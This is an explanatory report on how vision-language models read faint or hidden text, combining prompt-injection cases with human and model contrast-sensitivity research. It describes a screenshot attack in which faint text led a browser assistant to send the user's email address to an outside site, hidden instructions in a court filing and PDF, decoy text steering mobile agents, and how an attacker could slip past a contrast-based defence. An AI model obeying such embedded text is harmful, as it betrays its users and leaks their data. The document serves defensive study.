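# Robustness of vision-language models to low-contrast and human-invisible text

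## Faint text in an image and how a model receives it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use VLMs to read receipts and forms, answer questions about photographs, and operate web browsers from screenshots. VLMs can read text too faint for people to notice, and they sometimes act on it.

On October 21, 2025, the browser maker Brave published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, in which Chaikin and Sahib described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet's assistant lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask a question about it. The researchers placed an image on a page with instructions in faint light blue letters on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot and asked only who the author was, the assistant treated the faint letters as part of the request. The programmer Simon Willison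 copied out the hidden text in his notes on the disclosure, also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. It told the assistant to find the user's email address on an account page and pass it to an outside website.

This is a case of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. The instructions need not be faint. In the same post, Chaikin and Sahib described Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open. For the Comet attack to work, some part of the system had to read text that the user would miss, and the model had to treat that text as instructions.

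Brave's researchers could not determine how Comet read the text, because Comet is not open-source. It may have used optical character recognition (OCR), a separate program that turns pictures of letters into characters and passes them to the language model as ordinary text, or the VLM may have read the pixels itself. If Comet used OCR, the case is evidence about that program's sensitivity to faint print and about a language model that trusts its input, but not about whether a VLM can read such print itself. The disclosure shows that the attack can work, but little more, because it gives no colour values, success rate or test with viewers. The claim that the text was hard to see rests on the researchers' own judgement.

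### Text in the file and text in the picture

News coverage tends to confuse the Comet screenshot trick with hiding text in a web page or PDF. Unlike an image, a web page or PDF stores characters as data, along with instructions for drawing them. Software can extract the characters without drawing anything, so it extracts white, tiny or off-page letters like any others.

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a civil case in Connecticut, filed a motion that contained white text on a white background. The text, in 3-point type according to *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), asked any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it. The judge was reading the docket on paper and noticed only odd stretches of blank space (Harris Beach Murtha, *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, 2026).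 In his decision, quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), he explains that the hidden command is meant to pass for one from the system's operator. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. A year earlier, a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned that an AI assistant summarising a brief takes in the whole text layer, including what no reader sees (Techdirt, *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, 2026).

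When a page with white text on a white background is converted to an image, the text disappears because its pixels have exactly the same values as the background. Nothing that works from the image, including OCR, can recover it. An otherwise careful account by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha is therefore wrong to say that OCR, like a parser, extracts every character whatever its colour.

A small test from November 2026, reported in James Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026), isolates the text layer more cleanly. Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF with five visible problems. A second version looked the same on the page but had a sixth problem in its text layer. Both assistants solved the sixth problem when it was there and remarked that it did not appear on the printed page. Howard ran each condition once per assistant and did not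 control how they processed the PDF, so the test can't estimate how often this happens. It does show that a system that reads the file as well as the picture can produce different work from PDFs that look identical.

Perplexity's Comet browser has had trouble with both kinds of hidden text. Brave reported an earlier flaw to Perplexity in July 2025, and Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* illustrates the danger with white text on a white web page, which is stored as text in the page's file.

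Hidden text in a file and faint text in an image also call for different defences. A defender can render the file's page, see which characters leave a visible mark, and drop the rest. Faint text in the pixels has no separate text layer to compare with the image. The Connecticut plaintiff seems to have understood this. The court sanctioned him by making him file on paper, and The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a report in Russian, relays his objection that light grey text could still appear on a paper document which the court would then scan. Printing and scanning destroy the text layer but leave light grey ink as slightly darker pixels.

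### From pixel levels to the language model

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, which give its levels of red, green and blue. A screenshot takes these levels directly from the computer's rendering of the page. The levels then go through several steps before reaching the language model.

The first step is **resizing**. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out how four services handle an image's size before the model receives it. Claude models from version 4.7 on shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 squares of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI's default, for the two models they tested, keeps images at full size and rejects any that need more than 30,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The host of the open model Qwen3.8-27B shrinks only images that need more than 16,384 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Google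 does not publish a pixel limit for Gemini. Vohra and Xu estimated from the letters that one Gemini model could read that its default keeps a long side of roughly 2,300 to 2,600 pixels.

A full-screen capture of 1920 by 1080 pixels falls below all these limits (it takes about 2,700 of Claude's squares), so resizing removes nothing from ordinary screenshots. Large photographs and scans do lose faint detail. Claude's rule reduces a photo of 4000 by 3000 pixels to 2212 by 1659, about 55% of its original width. If a letter stroke in that photo is one pixel wide and eight levels darker than the paper, shrinking averages it with the neighbouring pixels and leaves it only four or five levels darker.

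Letter size limits what a model can read, separately from contrast. Vohra and Xu tested black print on white. On their smallest canvas, the capital height at which a model could read half the codes was 6 pixels or less for every model. The court filing's 3-point type, drawn at 96 pixels per inch, would have capitals about 3 pixels tall, so it would have been hard to read from the image even in black.

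**Rescaling** follows. The software divides each level by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a spread:

value = (level / 255 − mean) / spread

Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the documentation for a widely used software library, says that each model comes with a settings file containing the mean and spread, so that new images match the ones the model trained on. For the open model Qwen3-VL, cdreetz's copy of the settings, *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct / preprocessor_config.json*, lists both numbers as 0.5 in every colour channel, so black becomes −1 and white becomes +1. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, uses numbers that differ slightly between channels. OpenCLIP, an open version of it, lists a mean of about 0.48 and a spread of about 0.27 for red.

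Engineers call this step normalisation. It uses the same mean and spread for every image, so a faint letter keeps its contrast relative to the full range. A difference of eight levels, for example, is 3.1% of the distance from black to white both before and after the step. Readers may confuse it with contrast normalisation, in which the software measures an image or a region and stretches it to a standard contrast, which can amplify faint text.

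The software cuts the image into small squares called patches. In Qwen3-VL, a patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into lists of features, and each patch can influence the features of the others. A smaller network, the merger, then combines each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token, a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model also takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. This may matter for fine marks, because information from early processing can reach the language model without passing through the whole encoder. *Qwen3.8-27B Vision*, by immanuelpeter, documents the same patch size and grouping in the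 newer Qwen3.8-27B.

Other models, such as Google's Gemma 3, compress more. Gemma 3 works on images of 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model divides each image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and then reduces the 4,096 patches to 256 visual tokens by averaging. Each token represents an area of 56 by 56 pixels, which can hold several letters of normal print.

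The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question in one sequence. Nothing in the format marks some tokens as instructions and others as content. The model has to learn that difference in training, and prompt injection succeeds where it has not learned it well enough.

A person looking at the same image sees it on a screen at some brightness setting, with reflections from the room on top, and through an eye that blurs and adds noise. None of this affects the model's input. If the image isn't resized, levels 247 and 255 always reach the encoder as distinct numbers. Many models compute in a 16-bit format that rounds values, but near white the rounding is still finer than one level on Qwen's scale.

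Even when the input is exact, the model may not use all of it, because the encoder's weights determine which differences affect the features, and the encoder discards a great deal. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tested whether short access codes could be reconstructed from a model's visual tokens. With Gemma 4 and Fuyu, which have no separate vision encoder, the method recovered 21 and 22 of 24 codes, respectively. With Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which have one, it could locate the text but recovered no codes. Qwen3-VL reads text well, with tens of millions of text-recognition samples in its training data, so its tokens must carry the letters in some form that the method could not decode. Measurements are needed to determine how faint a letter can be before the tokens no longer carry it.

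### Contrast and opacity

Studies describe faint text in several ways that are easy to confuse. Most start from relative luminance, the amount of light a colour gives off on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Below, *B* is the luminance of the background and *T* is that of the text.

- **Weber contrast** is the difference relative to the background: (*B* − *T*) / *B* for dark text on a light ground. "Contrast" without further comment means this one.
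- **Michelson contrast** is the difference relative to the sum: (lighter − darker) / (lighter + darker). Vision scientists use it for striped test patterns, which have no clear background.
- **The web-accessibility contrast ratio** is (lighter + 0.05) / (darker + 0.05). It runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white. The added 0.05 stands for room light that the screen reflects. The usual accessibility standard asks for at least 4.5:1 in body text.

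Opacity is a drawing setting that determines how much of the text colour is blended with the background. Black text at 3% opacity on white is 3% black and 97% white, so its level is 0.97 × 255 = 247.35, which is stored in the file as 247.

Levels are not proportional to light, so luminance takes one more step. sRGB, the standard colour encoding for screens, defines it for all but the darkest levels as

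luminance = ((level / 255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

For level 247, the fraction is 0.9686, the bracketed term is 0.9703, and the luminance is 0.930. White has luminance 1, so the Weber contrast is 1 − 0.930, or 7.0%. The Michelson contrast is 0.070 / 1.930, or 3.6%, and the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.980, or 1.07 to 1. The contrast of the same text can therefore be reported as "3%", "3.6%", "7%" or "1.07", depending on the convention.

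The same 3% opacity gives other results on other backgrounds:

| Text at 3% opacity | Stored levels (text, background) | Weber | Michelson | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 247, 255 | 7.0% | 3.6% | 1.07 |
| Black on mid-grey | 124, 128 | 6.6% | 3.4% | 1.06 |
| White on black | 8, 0 | undefined | 100% | 1.05 |

On a mid-grey background the Weber contrast hardly changes, but the difference the model receives falls from eight levels to four. On black, the Weber formula divides by zero and the Michelson formula gives its maximum even for very faint text. The contrast ratio is the most sensible of the three for dark backgrounds because of its added 0.05. The result also depends on the blending method. Most software blends the stored levels, as above, but a program that blends light intensities would store level 252 for the same black text on white, with a Weber contrast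 of about 3%. If a study reports only opacity, readers can't work out the contrast or the difference in levels.

Luminance also leaves out colour. In the sRGB standard, blue contributes only about 7% of the luminance of white, so two colours can differ by dozens of levels in the blue channel and have almost equal luminance. A viewer may still tell them apart by hue, so a luminance formula alone would not establish whether people could see Brave's light blue text on yellow.

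### The question

Suppose an image contains letters at level 247 on a background of 255. They could be an instruction that someone hid from the user, but they could just as well be the faded total on an old receipt, a pencil note on a scanned form, or a greyed-out button that an assistant should not try to press. In the last three cases, a model that ignored everything below some contrast would miss marks the user needs it to take into account. Can a model disregard text that people cannot see and still read faint content that matters?

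Faint text that matters to the user and text hidden from the user may have the same pixels. A rule based on contrast alone can separate them only if all the text that matters is above the lowest contrast people can see and all the hidden text is below it. Whether this is so depends on that limit, which varies with the screen, the viewer and the size of the letters.

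## What it means for text to be invisible to people

People can miss text in an image for four different reasons:

- **The text is below their detection threshold.** They cannot tell the image from one without the text. On most screens, small letters at level 254 on a white background of 255 would be an example.
- **They detect the text but cannot read it.** The last line of a faded receipt may look like a grey smear.
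- **They could read the text but do not notice it.** Someone filling in a form may never look at a pale line of print along its top edge.
- **The display never shows the text.** A screenshot is a full rectangle, but many phones have rounded corners and a hole for the camera.

Even high-contrast text is invisible to the user if it sits in a part of the screenshot that the display never shows. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the Google Pixel 4's corner radius as 132 pixels. Twelve pixels below the top edge, the visible screen therefore starts about 77 pixels in from the side of the screenshot, which leaves room for a few short words in ordinary black text. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the camera hole to cover part of a decoy button. Software that knows the phone's shape can blank these pixels before a model receives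 them, without removing anything the user can see on the phone. But anyone who opens the same screenshot on a laptop will see the corners in full.

### The contrast sensitivity function

Whether people can detect or read faint text depends mostly on its contrast and size. Vision scientists usually study this with gratings, which are stripes whose luminance rises and falls smoothly. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer detects the grating at a stated rate. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) plots the inverse of this threshold against spatial frequency, so a threshold of 1% is a sensitivity of 100. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the curve as the boundary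 between visible and invisible gratings.

The threshold depends partly on how the experimenter measures it. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, acted as their own observers and adjusted the contrast until they could barely see the stripes. Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987), in *Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision*, used forced choice. A grating appeared on the left or right of a screen, the observer picked a side, and the threshold was the contrast that gave 75% correct answers. Forced choice is more reliable because people differ in how sure they want to be before they say they see something.

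The CSF is band-pass, meaning it is highest at middle spatial frequencies and falls off on both sides. Campbell and Robson found the peak at 4 cycles per degree, with thresholds below 1% in Michelson contrast. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts it between 2 and 4, and *Beauty and the beholder* gives a range of 2 to 6 for individuals. Sensitivity to fine stripes drops because the eye's optics blur them. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop for coarse stripes to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system damp each other's responses. This makes people less sensitive to gradual changes such as shadows.

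In dim conditions, contrast sensitivity grows with the square root of the light that reaches the retina, and in bright conditions it levels off. Enlarging a pattern also makes it easier to detect, but only up to a certain size. Campbell and Robson noted that thresholds rise when fewer than four cycles of a grating are visible. A letter has only a few strokes, so grating thresholds probably overestimate how well people detect letters.

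Distance matters mainly because it changes the size of the pattern on the retina. Doubling the distance doubles the spatial frequency, which can move small print far down the right-hand slope of the curve. The peak moves towards coarser patterns when people see an image only briefly, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Age reduces sensitivity to medium and fine detail, which University of Iowa Health Care attributes to changes in the retina and in the clear parts of the eye.

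People can read quickly even when text differs from its background only in hue. They are less sensitive to fine colour patterns than to fine light and dark ones, but in *Psychophysics of reading. XI*, eight people with normal vision read more than 300 words per minute when the text had strong red-green contrast.

Observers differ in contrast sensitivity even under the same conditions. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fitted a single model of an average observer to 18 datasets, covering luminance, size, colour and several other factors. In one of the larger datasets, with 23 people, the standard deviation between observers was about 2.8 decibels, which is a factor of 1.4 in contrast.

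### Thresholds for letters and reading

Recognising a pattern can take much more contrast than detecting it. Campbell and Robson found that, at 8 cycles per degree, an observer could tell smooth stripes from sharp-edged ones only at about 40 times the threshold contrast. At 1.4 cycles per degree, he could tell them apart almost as soon as he could see any stripes. Small letters also need substantially more contrast to identify than to detect, according to work by Ginsburg that Legge and colleagues cite. As small print fades, people can therefore still see a mark after they can no longer read it.

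Clinicians usually use the Pelli-Robson chart to test how well people can read faint letters. According to Precision Vision's *The Pelli-Robson Chart* (2013), the letters are all the same size and are arranged in groups of three, with each group fainter than the last. They are 4.8 cm tall, or almost 3° at the usual distance of 1 metre. Their contrast falls from 100% to 0.56%, and each group has about 71% of the contrast of the one before, according to *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*.

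The score is the base-10 logarithm of sensitivity, so a person who scores 2.0 can read letters at 1% contrast. *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity* treats a score of 2.0 (1% contrast) as normal, 1.5 (3.2%) or less as impairment, and 1.0 (10%) or less as disability. *The relationship between visual function and physical performance*, a study of older adults, treats 1.3 (5%) or less as severe impairment.

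Moving the chart closer helps some people more than others. Njeru, Osman and Brown (2021), in *The Effect of Test Distance on Visual Contrast Sensitivity*, found that students with low vision could read letters at about 40% of their previous threshold contrast when they sat closer than 1 metre. For patients over 65, moving the chart from 3 metres to 1 metre made no difference. The chart's letters were close to the smallest the students could make out, while the older patients saw them near the peak of their CSF.

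Reading takes more contrast than naming single letters. Legge and colleagues had people read aloud from lines of text that drifted across a bright monitor, and sped up the text until the readers made mistakes. With letters 1° wide, two observers read close to 300 words per minute at full contrast, nearly 200 at a Michelson contrast of 10%, and roughly 30 at about 2%. Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of reading*, likewise conclude that under good conditions, a tenfold cut from full contrast has little effect on reading speed.

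Low contrast slows reading much more when letters are small. At 10% contrast, with letters 0.25° wide, one of the two observers read at a quarter of her full speed and the other could not read at all, though both had good eyesight and plenty of practice. For one of them, Legge and colleagues found that reading needed about four times as much contrast as recognising single letters, at every size they compared.

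These thresholds are far below the minimum contrast for web accessibility. The usual standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1, or 3:1 for large text, and exempts inactive controls. On white, the lightest grey text that meets the 4.5:1 minimum is level 118, which has a Michelson contrast of 69%, about 35 times the contrast at which Legge's observers could just read large letters. The guidelines are meant to make reading comfortable, including for people with some loss of vision, so text that fails them can still be easy to see.

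### The claim about 5% opacity

Zhang and colleagues write that text below about 5% opacity is under the typical human detection threshold in normal viewing. They did not test this on people, and the only work they cite for it, by Campbell and Robson, measured thresholds for gratings, not for letters at different opacities. Campbell and Robson's results for coarse patterns also suggest the opposite, because black text at 5% opacity on white has a Michelson contrast of 5.9%, several times the threshold at the peak of the contrast sensitivity function.

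Legge and colleagues' data on single letters allow a better check. The smallest letters their observers could recognise grew as contrast fell, roughly in proportion to contrast to the power of −0.46. At full contrast, the observers had an average acuity of 20/15, which corresponds to letters about 0.06° tall. The last column of the table applies this rule to a 24-inch, 1920 by 1080 monitor seen from 60 cm, where one degree covers about 38 pixels. The figures are rough because they assume that lowercase letters are half as tall as the font size.

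| Black text on white | Stored level | Weber | Michelson | Smallest font with recognisable letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level darker | 254 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 57 pixels |
| 2% opacity | 250 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 27 pixels |
| 3% opacity | 247 | 7.0% | 3.6% | 22 pixels |
| 5% opacity | 242 | 11.2% | 5.9% | 17 pixels |

Many web pages set body text at 16 pixels. At 5% opacity, single letters of that size are about at the limit of what people with good eyesight can make out, and reading whole sentences would take more contrast. The claim of invisibility is therefore roughly right about reading small print, but it is wrong for a 40-pixel heading, even at 2% opacity. On the Pelli-Robson chart, whose letters are much larger, someone with a score of 1.0 could still read text at a Weber contrast of 11%.

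The claim that text is invisible is even weaker if it means that people can't detect the text at all. From a distance, a line of small text looks like a pale grey bar. If the letters cover a fifth of the bar, text at 5% opacity gives the bar an average Michelson contrast of about 1.2%. Many people would probably notice a faint streak if they looked at the right spot, even though they couldn't read the text.

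The claim also leaves out the background and the screen, and the same pixels can be obvious at night but invisible in sunlight. White text at 5% opacity on black is stored as level 13 out of 255. On a screen whose white has a luminance of 500 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), the letters add about 2 cd/m² to the background. At night, if the screen's black gives off 0.5 cd/m², the letters are five times as bright as the background. If sunlight reflecting off the screen adds 500 cd/m², their Weber contrast falls to 0.4%.

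An ordinary 8-bit image has almost no room near white for large text that nobody could see, because the smallest possible difference, one level, has a Weber contrast of about 0.9%, close to the 1% at which people with normal vision read the Pelli-Robson chart. When Cai and colleagues compared models with people, the steps in 8-bit images were often larger than human thresholds, so they had to feed the models unrounded values. Some screens can't show steps as small as one level. *Feasibility of a Web-Based Survey of Hallucinations and Assessment of Visual Function*, which describes a letter test for patients' home computers, allows for 6-bit displays, which have 64 levels. Unless such a display blends neighbouring levels, a one-level difference in an 8-bit image either disappears or becomes a jump of about four levels.

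### A study with 195 people

Li and colleagues did test people, in a paper dated November 9, 2026. They added faint text near the top of the screen in mobile apps, where it helped steer AI agents towards a decoy button. The text differed from its background by 12 levels. On white, that would be a Michelson contrast of 5.5%, nearly the same as black text at 5% opacity. Text 12 levels darker than a mid-grey background would have a contrast of 10.6%. Li and colleagues do not report the background colour, the letter size or the participants' screens, so the text cannot be compared with measured thresholds.

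Of the 195 participants, 186 filled in a questionnaire with screenshots and nine used an app on their own devices. When they first saw the screenshot, 88.7% of the 186 reported nothing abnormal. The others mentioned things like a missing back button or an unusual layout, but no one mentioned the faint text. Since the questionnaire asked about abnormalities, people probably looked more carefully than they would in everyday use. Zero mentions among 186 people is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

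The researchers then told participants where to look. Of the 186, 37.1% still could not see the text, about 21.5% could see it only after they increased the brightness or zoomed in, and the remaining 41% or so presumably saw it without such help. Even at six times magnification, 35.5% said they could not see it. All nine people who used the app completed their task without noticing the text, and only two could faintly see it once they knew where it was.

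Surprisingly, magnifying the text hardly changed the share of people who couldn't see it. On a white background, 12 levels would give more than twice the contrast that Legge's observers needed to read large letters, so most people with normal eyesight should have seen the enlarged text. Perhaps the screens were dim, or the questionnaire software compressed the screenshots and blurred the text away. Some people may also have answered carelessly. A forced-choice test, in which people choose which of two screenshots contains the text, would have made the answers easier to trust.

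The same text was invisible to different people in different ways. For about 41% of those who saw the screenshots, it was above the detection threshold but unnoticed. Some of them may have seen only a smudge, since they reported whether they saw the text, not whether they could read it. For about a fifth, the text was below the threshold until they changed the brightness or the size. For a little over a third, it seems to have stayed below the threshold throughout. The text was on the display the whole time, unlike a button behind a camera.

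### Choosing a reference viewer

Text is arguably invisible only to a particular person in particular conditions. Faint text can become readable to a younger viewer, on a brighter screen or from closer up, and sunlight can hide text that is easy to read indoors. The pixels contain no information about the viewer or the viewing conditions. If so, the image alone cannot define which text a model should ignore as invisible.

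A defence can define a reference viewer and apply the same definition to every image. Engineers often do this. The web-accessibility ratio, for example, assumes the same reflected light in every room. Cai and colleagues assumed a display with a peak of 400 cd/m² and 60 pixels per degree, and called the resolution figure arbitrary. A defence could similarly specify a screen, a viewing distance and an observer, convert each piece of text to a contrast and a size in degrees, and use measured thresholds to decide whether the observer could see it. The results would be wrong for some users, but developers could state them in advance and test them.

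The hard part is choosing the observer, because contrast sensitivity varies between people. A model like castleCSF predicts the average, so many people can see somewhat fainter patterns than it predicts. If sensitivity varies by a factor of 1.4 per standard deviation, a viewer two standard deviations above average needs a bit more than a quarter of the contrast needed by a viewer two standard deviations below. A defence that removes only what a keen-eyed viewer cannot see would remove little that users can see, but it would leave in text that many of them miss. Basing the defence on a weak-eyed viewer would catch more hidden text but also remove faint print that other users can read.

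CSF data are also hard to apply to photographs, because most come from simple patterns on plain backgrounds, whereas text in a photograph may have leaves or fabric behind it that make it harder to see. A simple blur is not enough to identify text that people can't see, because it mainly removes fine detail. It can erase small black print that everyone can read but leave large faint letters in the image. Wolff and colleagues did find that a fixed blur roughly matches the human CSF when people see an image for only a fifth of a second, and that it made image classifiers' mistakes more like people's.

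The most serious objection to a reference viewer based on thresholds is that it estimates what people can see without accounting for attention. Participants in Li's study missed text that many of them could see once they knew where to look. An attacker who knew the reference viewer's threshold could make text slightly stronger than that and put it where people rarely look. The defence would then treat the text as visible and pass it to the model, even if no user noticed it.

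## How sensitive models are to faint patterns

Researchers have tried to measure contrast sensitivity functions for neural networks as well as for people, but the hard part is deciding what counts as detection. A person in a forced-choice test picks left or right, but a vision encoder only produces features, and a full VLM produces text that depends on the wording of the question.

In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021) trained networks that output an image of the same kind as their input to undo the blur and noise of the human eye. They then fed the networks faint stripes and measured sensitivity as the contrast of the stripes in the output divided by their contrast in the input. The best network followed the human CSF with an error of 11% of the maximum sensitivity. Networks trained to correct for coloured lighting did not develop a human-like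 curve, and deeper networks removed blur and noise better but had less human-like curves. The human curve may therefore be partly an adaptation to a blurry, noisy eye. VLMs have no such eye, so there is little reason to expect their curves to match the human one.

Other researchers trained a small classifier on a network's features to compare contrasts. Cai and colleagues objected that this biases the result, because the classifier is trained on the task being tested.

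### Measuring the distance between features

Cai and colleagues instead compared an encoder's features for two images, such as a plain grey one and one with a faint pattern. They treated each set of features as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and calculated the angle between the two arrows:

distance = arccos(similarity) / π

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A distance of 0 means the arrows point the same way, so the pattern has not changed the direction.

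There is no set angle at which an encoder counts as seeing a pattern, so this does not give a threshold. Cai and colleagues therefore scored each encoder on how well its distances followed human thresholds. For the detection tests, they took 20 points along the human threshold curve, varied the contrast at each from half the threshold to double, and calculated the rank correlation between these multiples of the threshold and the distances. An encoder scores 1 only if its distance grows with contrast and is the same at the human threshold for every pattern.

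The study's list of 45 models contains 43 encoders, from families such as OpenCLIP, DINOv2 (trained on images without captions) and SAM (trained to outline objects). The other two entries are for comparison. One is ColorVideoVDP, a video-quality measure that models human vision, and the other is the raw pixels with no encoder at all. Eight of the nine tests use the correlation score:

| Test | Raw pixels | Best encoder | ColorVideoVDP |
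|---|---|---|---|
| Grey stripes, coarse to fine | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Grey noise, coarse to fine | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Red-green stripes | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Yellow-violet stripes | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Stripes in dim to bright images | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Small to large patches of stripes | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Stripes on top of other stripes | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Stripes on top of noise | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

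On grey stripes, only nine of the 43 encoders scored higher than raw pixels. Cai and colleagues conclude that encoders tend to respond less to low contrast than people do, and that their response varies irregularly with spatial frequency. For some encoders, the distance was zero on most patterns near the human threshold. But even ColorVideoVDP scored only 0.55 on this test, so a low score is weak evidence that an encoder's sensitivity differs from a person's.

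As images got darker, all the encoders lost sensitivity faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because most training photographs are well exposed and contain little information in their dark areas. The sRGB encoding probably contributes too. On the 400 cd/m² display they assumed, the peak of a 5% contrast pattern is about three levels above a background of 100 cd/m², but less than half a level above a background of 1 cd/m². Faint text may therefore be harder for a model to detect in a dark image than in a bright one, even at the same contrast.

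The ninth test measured contrast constancy. People see roughly the same contrast in a clearly visible pattern whether its stripes are coarse or fine, so an object looks much the same from near and far. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came fairly close to this, but only one encoder had a smaller error than raw pixels, which respond equally to coarse and fine stripes anyway.

It is hard to draw conclusions about faint text from these distances. Each distance summarises all of an encoder's features, so a small letter that strongly changes a few patches can produce the same distance as a slight change across the whole image. A language model may be able to use a difference that barely changes the distance. Cai and colleagues didn't test the encoders of the Qwen and InternVL models, which are more relevant to VLMs than SAM's.

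### Masking

Encoders were most like people in contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another of similar fineness and direction harder to see, as leaves or fabric can hide faint text.

In people, a background pattern too faint to see hardly affects the threshold for detecting another pattern. Once the background becomes visible, the threshold rises with the background's contrast. However, if the two patterns' stripes line up exactly, a barely visible background makes the other pattern easier to detect.

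Several DINOv2 encoders matched the human masking data better than ColorVideoVDP, and the best scored 0.98 for stripes on noise. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders learn masking because photographs are full of overlapping textures, whereas barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds are rare. The result does not hold for every encoder. Versions of OpenCLIP scored from 0.35 to 0.88 for stripes on stripes.

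*JLD* (2026) found a similar effect with a measure of image difference fitted to an encoder without human judgements. The measure's response to added stripes fell as the contrast of the surrounding texture rose, with a median rank correlation of −0.89 over 16 images. But the measure did not reproduce the human contrast sensitivity function (CSF), as it peaked at a lower spatial frequency.

An encoder with human-like masking responds less to letters over a busy background than over a plain one. The gap between what people can see and what the model can use may therefore be smaller on busy backgrounds. A defence can't use a single contrast limit for the whole image, because letters that people can't see against foliage would count as visible under a limit based on blank paper.

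### Asking a model whether it sees a pattern

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested eight full VLMs, all open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5, InternVL3, LLaVA and Magma families. They showed each model images of noise filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies and asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" They used 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8, and 25 wordings of the question, with ten different noise images for each combination of contrast, frequency and wording.

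For each frequency and wording, the researchers fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c / α)^β)

Here, *c* is the contrast, α determines where the curve rises, and β determines how steeply it rises. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which P is 50%, which equals α × (ln 2)^(1/β), and sensitivity as 1 divided by the threshold. For example, if α were 0.05 and β were 2, the threshold would be about 0.042 and the sensitivity about 24. They averaged the results over the 25 wordings.

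The correlation between a model's curve and the human contrast sensitivity function ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A high correlation means only that the curves have a similar shape. The root mean square error, which measures the absolute difference in sensitivity, was lowest for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 109.8, but that model's correlation was only 0.54. No model's curve matched the human curve in both shape and scale. Four of the eight models had errors between 130.6 and 131.6, including the two with the most human-like shapes. This suggests that the sensitivities of these four models were all close to zero on the human scale, so their errors mostly reflect the height of the human curve.

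The wording of the question made a large difference for some models, especially the InternVL2.5 ones, while LLaVA was more consistent. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the questions differed in meaning. One asked whether there was "a noise" on the image, and others asked about "a design" or "a composition". A careful person looking at clearly visible noise might say yes to the first and no to the others.

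Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested whether being sensitive to a frequency makes a model more vulnerable to changes at that frequency. They added noise to one band of frequencies in photographs, or filtered that band out, and had InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B classify the results. They kept the total change in pixel values the same for every band. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model was most sensitive, and noise reduced it more than filtering did. The evidence is limited because both models come from the same family. Photographs may also carry the most useful information at those frequencies, in which case any model would lose the most accuracy there. Ruling this out would require testing models whose sensitivity peaks at different frequencies.

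### Problems with the yes-or-no thresholds

The contrasts were too widely spaced to measure human-level sensitivity. With 160 values from 0 to 0.8, each step is about 0.005, so the faintest pattern corresponds to a sensitivity of about 200 and the next to about 100. A sensitivity much above 200 would come from the fitted curve, not from any pattern shown to the model. Rounding of pixel values could be an even tighter limit. If the images were in the usual 8-bit format, one level at the study's average luminance would change the luminance by about 1% to 2%, depending on the assumed screen, so much of a pattern with 0.5% contrast would have disappeared before it reached the model.

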